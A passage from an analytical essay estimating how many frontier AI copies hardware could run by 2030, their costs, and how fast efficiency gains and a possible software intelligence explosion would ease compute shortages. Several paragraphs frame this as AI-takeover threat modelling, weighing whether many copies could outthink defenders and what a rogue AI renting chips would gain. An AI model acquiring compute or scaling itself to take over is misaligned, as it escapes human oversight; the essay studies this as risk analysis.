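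By the earlier estimates, a third of the hardware of autumn 2026 could run about 3 to 15 million frontier copies. If each copy still needed as much hardware as it does now, that number would rise by 2030 to between 20 and 110 million on the low path and between 125 and 620 million on the middle path. At about 1.3 worker-equivalents per copy, the copies on the middle path could do the work of 160 to 800 million people. Hardware growth alone could bring their output close to that of the world's billion knowledge workers, but only near the top of that range.

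### Who would pay for it

Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion to build, or $10 to $13 billion a year to rent. At those prices, the paths would cost this much in 2030:

| Path | Construction during 2030 | Yearly rent for all hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1 trillion | $1.2 to $1.6 trillion |
| Middle | $4.8 trillion | $2.9 to $3.8 trillion |
| High | $7.5 trillion | $3.9 to $5 trillion |

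In March 2026, forecasts put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at about $600 billion for the year. Patel expected the whole supply chain to spend around $1 trillion, so even the low path would require companies to keep investing at the 2026 rate for four more years. *AI in 2030* projected that AI labs would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year before 2030, which is too little to pay for any of these paths. Labs' revenue has since grown much faster than that, but a shortage of money still seems more likely to limit the middle path than a shortage of lithography machines.

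The middle path could pay for itself if AI did enough paid work. The rent comes to about $4,000 to $24,000 a year for each of the path's 160 to 800 million worker-equivalents. Many office workers in rich countries earn more than that, so the price looks affordable. But customers would also have to find hundreds of millions of workers' worth of tasks for AI to do, which is harder. Nvidia's profit margin of over 70% leaves room for prices to fall, which would make every path cheaper.

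### What could change the pace

Weak revenue would slow the growth of hardware supply the most. The rental discounts of late 2026 may be an early sign of it, although customers are still committing to memory purchases years ahead. Companies have paid in advance for much of the next stage of growth. Google's 2026 budget, for example, includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. A fall in demand might therefore take a year or more to slow deliveries, and it wouldn't remove chips that are already running.

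Grid limits or local bans would have less effect if developers could build elsewhere. Most AI data centres are in the United States, but Patel points out that companies can choose among 50 states and are also building in India, Malaysia and Australia. A national ban on new sites would be much harder to avoid, at least for a few years.

Specialised inference chips could speed growth, but designs differ in which scarce parts they use. Chips like Cerebras' can avoid HBM, but they use far more processor silicon. V4 Pro would fill 19 Cerebras wafers, whereas an eight-chip B300 server can hold it with processors that take up about a quarter of one wafer. Such chips would be an inefficient way to run more copies if processor silicon runs short next.

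Chips that use ordinary memory instead of HBM could run many copies, each very slow. A wafer of ordinary memory holds about four times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, but Patel estimates that along the same length of chip edge, ordinary memory delivers 64 to 128 GB per second and HBM4 about 2.5 TB. He sees little demand for slow copies, since he thinks Anthropic could already sell Opus 4.6 at half speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, and it doesn't. If that price is proportional to chip time, an operator who cared only about the number of copies could run eight to ten times as many at half speed on the same chips, as long as their caches fit in memory.

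## How quickly efficiency gains loosen the limit

The projected numbers of copies for 2030 are based on the hardware each copy needed in 2026. Each will probably need less by then, because models have been getting cheaper to run every year. Prices give a rough idea of how fast hardware needs are falling, although only part of each price cut comes from using less hardware.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

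*The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls to about 8% of its starting level in a year (0.53⁴), or about 13-fold.

*Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, describes Emberson and Roodman's method. They used five benchmarks: practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition, the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, the science questions of GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles, and Mystery Game Puzzles. For each benchmark score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. Cost depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, so a model that charges a tenth as much per token but writes ten times as much is no cheaper.

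In their most striking example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. (The score is adjusted so that guessing earns zero. With four choices per question, 75% corresponds to 81.25% right answers.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop in price. That is more than 80-fold a year, six times the average rate, so the example is a poor guide to the general trend.

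Costs fell 39 to 43% a quarter on the games (about 7- to 10-fold a year) and 50 to 52% on mathematics (about 16- to 19-fold). The rate depends even more on how long ago a model first reached a given score. On average, the cost of a score falls 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reaches it and 32% a quarter (just under 5-fold a year) two years later. One possible explanation, which the report didn't test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

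Emberson and Roodman warn against treating their numbers as exact. They have only three years of data, developers may train models specifically for the tests, and real customers don't switch to the cheapest model every time one appears. More fundamentally, METR (2026) points out that the cost of a fixed score is finite only for a model that can reach that score. The 13-fold rate therefore describes only tasks that some model can already do.

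### Slower estimates

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. They calculated costs by multiplying archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks. They then excluded any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, and fitted a trend in cost at a constant score. Including those models made the declines smaller by almost a factor of two. The software engineering data are also limited, with usable results for only 19 models.

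An older estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. Gundlach and colleagues think theirs is lower partly because the older one used prices per token. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per question, because it uses so many tokens to answer.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured prices across the whole market for text and code models. Zhu estimated each model's capability from public benchmarks, then used posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 to estimate how the price per token changed at constant capability. It fell about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), or only 1.7-fold. The average posted price rose slightly, and all of the fall at constant capability came from better models entering at similar prices. Half of that fall came in two months, when the index first included models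 such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano.

Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, but the current version of the paper withdraws an earlier result. The token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and the margins of error allow for either a rise or a fall in the price. The sample covers only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, so it can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

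The 1.7-fold estimate is so far below the 13-fold one partly because Zhu's main index gives every listing equal weight, including expensive ones that few people use. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, the price fell about 7-fold a year, or more than 20-fold when Zhu weighted each model by its use. But that sample comes from one marketplace, and the lowest price for a moderately capable model fell only about 1.6-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the cost of the lowest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 1.7-fold a year, while that of the highest fell 31-fold. New, expensive abilities seem to get cheaper much faster than those that have been cheap for some time.

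At first, the high rates are the relevant ones for the number of copies, because a shortage would be worst for a newly developed system. But none of these benchmarks resembles a long agent session, where the context cache matters most. Caches have also been shrinking, at least in DeepSeek's models.

### Where the savings come from

AI customers pay less when chips improve, when software or smaller models do the same work with less computing, or when companies accept a smaller profit. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. They divided the fall in open-model prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year from what they call algorithmic progress.

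That threefold gain includes better software and smaller models, and the estimate doesn't separate the two. Better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs all count towards it. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. The last row of the table is whatever remains of the 5- to 10-fold total.

| Source of the saving | Yearly factor | Effect on copies per chip |
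|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.5 | None on chips already installed |
| Better software and smaller models | 3 | More copies, or more work from each |
| Thinner margins and other causes | 1.1 to 2.2 | None |

Margins seem to be shrinking. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cut or froze their prices within six weeks. A price cut from thinner margins helps customers but doesn't free any memory or processor time. Similarly, if Nvidia accepted a smaller profit on its chips, performance per dollar would rise but the chips wouldn't run faster.

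Even the threefold gain doesn't necessarily mean three times as many copies, because some of it may come from models that use fewer tokens per task. The number of copies rises only if each copy needs less memory or less computing per token.

By Epoch AI's index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and much of that growth came from newer chips. Multiplying this by the 3-fold software gain gives about 14-fold. That is much more defensible than multiplying by 13 to get 60-fold, which counts better chips twice because the 13-fold figure already includes them, along with thinner margins. The 14-fold estimate may still be a little high, because the index already counts newer chips' fast 4-bit arithmetic, and some of the software gains come from switching models to 4 bits.

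### How long a shortage would last

Suppose the first system that can do everything a human professional does needs a thousand times too much computing, so that hardware meant to do the work of a million people does the work of only a thousand. If the available work per dollar or per chip grows g-fold a year, a shortage of size S disappears after this many years:

years = ln(S) / ln(g)

| Assumption | Yearly gain | 100-fold shortage | 1,000-fold shortage |
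|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman's price trend | 13 | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues' slowest rate | 5 | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Software and smaller models, same chips | 3 | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| The same, plus hardware growth on the low path | 4.9 | 2.9 years | 4.4 years |
| The same, plus hardware growth on the middle path | 7.6 | 2.3 years | 3.4 years |

The first two rows use prices, so they describe a customer with a fixed budget. The last three measure physical capacity and exclude profit margins. With hardware growth included, a thousandfold shortage closes in 3.4 to 4.4 years, within a year or two of the price-based estimates. Closing it takes over six years for someone who can't get more chips, such as a thief with one stolen cluster.

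Prices fall more slowly as an ability gets older, but this makes little difference to a thousandfold shortage. If the quarterly fall shrank steadily from 66% to 32% over two years and then stayed there, the shortage would still take about 2.7 years to disappear. A millionfold shortage would take about seven years, compared with 5.4 if prices kept falling 13-fold a year.

### The frontier stays expensive

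One reply is that existing abilities get cheaper while the best systems get more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. If profit margins stayed the same, the computation per test rose even faster than the cost, at least 4.5-fold a year, while the world's arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. On that assumption, the world's chips could complete fewer frontier-level runs each year. The Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI finding that the cost of training frontier models has also risen, about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

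Higher spending also explains some of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues associate roughly half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond with higher inference costs, but much less of the improvement in mathematics and software engineering. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord raises the same issue for agents, which METR has found can complete increasingly long tasks.

Redwood Research tested this directly by capping what a model may spend on a task at a fraction of the human cost, from 1/4 down to 1/32. It then measured the longest tasks that models finish at least half the time within each cap. Progress was as fast under these caps as without them. Models complete few long tasks, and probably only the cheap ones, so the sample favours cheap successes. Redwood Research replies that only successes move the trend forward, so their cost is the relevant one. That seems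 right for past progress, but it doesn't show that the remaining long tasks will be cheap.

How much this reply matters depends on whether the danger comes from an absolute level of ability or from a lead over everyone else. If a human-level system is dangerous in large numbers, it stays dangerous after better systems appear, and its copies keep getting cheaper. If a takeover requires outthinking defenders who have the newest models, many copies of last year's model may achieve little. In either case, no system can yet do all of a professional's work, so the cost of running copies of one hasn't begun to fall. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

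### Cheaper use raises demand

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many more uses for cheap power. Whether the same happens with AI depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If the computing and price per task both fall g-fold, and demand has a price elasticity of ε, then:

- the number of tasks grows by a factor of g^ε
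- total computing grows by a factor of g^(ε − 1)

Efficiency gains make chips scarcer only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. With a tenfold gain and an elasticity of 1.5, people would run 32 times as many tasks and use about three times as much computing in total. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would run three times as many tasks on a third of the computing.

Spending in 2026 is consistent with an elasticity above 1. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include training. Models also became much more useful over those years, so it's hard to tell how much of the demand came from lower prices. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner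 that running an agent-based process will cost more than five times as much by 2028, despite efficiency gains. That increase would reflect changes in both how much people ask agents to do and what each step costs.

The Jevons effect will probably keep rents high, but it is a weak reason to expect few copies, because higher demand means that more copies are running, mostly for paying customers. A company that owns its chips gets the full benefit of better software whatever happens to rents. A rogue AI that has to rent chips would probably gain too. B300 rents rose 58% in the year to November 2026, so with a threefold gain in software efficiency, each dollar would still have bought about 1.9 times as much work.

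### Will the gains keep coming?

Some of the methods behind recent savings have limited room for further gains. Developers already store weights at 4 bits, which they can halve only twice more before reaching a single bit, and mixture-of-experts models already leave most of their weights unused for each token. Future savings therefore depend more on new ideas, and in research, each new idea often takes more effort than the last.

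The price data give only weak signs of a slowdown. Zhu's index shows no fall from January to July 2026, but the margin of error is wide, and during 2025 it fell in sudden, widely spaced steps. GPT-5.6 Luna's very low cost on GPQA Diamond shows that at least some prices kept falling.

If returns did decline, small changes would matter a lot. Suppose software makes models three times more efficient this year, but the logarithm of the yearly gain shrinks by a quarter each year after that. The total gain would never exceed 81-fold, so a thousandfold shortage would last until more hardware filled the gap. If the first year's gain were 13-fold and the decline were the same, closing a thousandfold shortage would take about four years, compared with 2.7 years without the decline. The case for short-lived scarcity is therefore much stronger for a 100-fold shortage than for one of several thousandfold.

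### AI that improves its own efficiency

Efficiency gains could instead speed up if AI takes over the research that produces them. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that better software would then allow more AI researchers, who would improve the software further, and that this loop could accelerate without more chips. They conclude that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, based on evidence of how much past research effort has improved algorithms.

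They also consider that training a new model from scratch takes months and that testing new algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of compute. Neither obstacle seems decisive to them, because more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for training runs and experiments, so both could get faster as the loop continues. A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. If all of that progress went into efficiency at the recent rate of threefold a year, efficiency would rise at least 27-fold within a year.

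The argument depends on r, the ratio of growth in software quality to growth in the research effort that produced it. In the research model from the section on extra copies, r is λ/β. When r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. A later post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, objects that counting only researchers overstates r, because labs have also been adding chips for experiments.

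The forum's automated summary of the post gives yearly growth rates, apparently in logarithms, of 1.1 for algorithms, 0.85 for research labour and 1.3 for computing. Dividing 1.1 by 0.85 gives an r of 1.3, which is above the threshold of 1 and would mean accelerating progress. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research input, total input grew by 1.15 a year and r falls to 0.96. Once AI does the research, better software increases the number of researchers but not the number of chips, so only the labour third of the input grows as software improves. That cuts r to about 0.3.

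The estimate of r depends heavily on Eth and Davidson's point that better algorithms can reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run proportionately more useful experiments as algorithms improve, both inputs grow with the software and r returns to about 0.96, which is too close to the threshold to be conclusive. If useful experiments must stay near the scale of the best models, the low figure is more realistic.

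The consequences for scarcity are very different. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, as in the earlier example. A thousandfold gain requires about ten doublings.

| Difference between λ and β | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| +0.39 | 24% shorter | 1.5 years |
| 0 | The same length | 3.8 years |
| −0.39 | 31% longer | 17 years |

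No one has yet observed the loop running without people. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether frontier models can automate AI research and development, and that in October 2026 they couldn't. Before that changes, labs could measure how much a shortage of chips slows research. The post on experiments suggests randomly assigning research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress, and separately testing how much past improvement came from better data.
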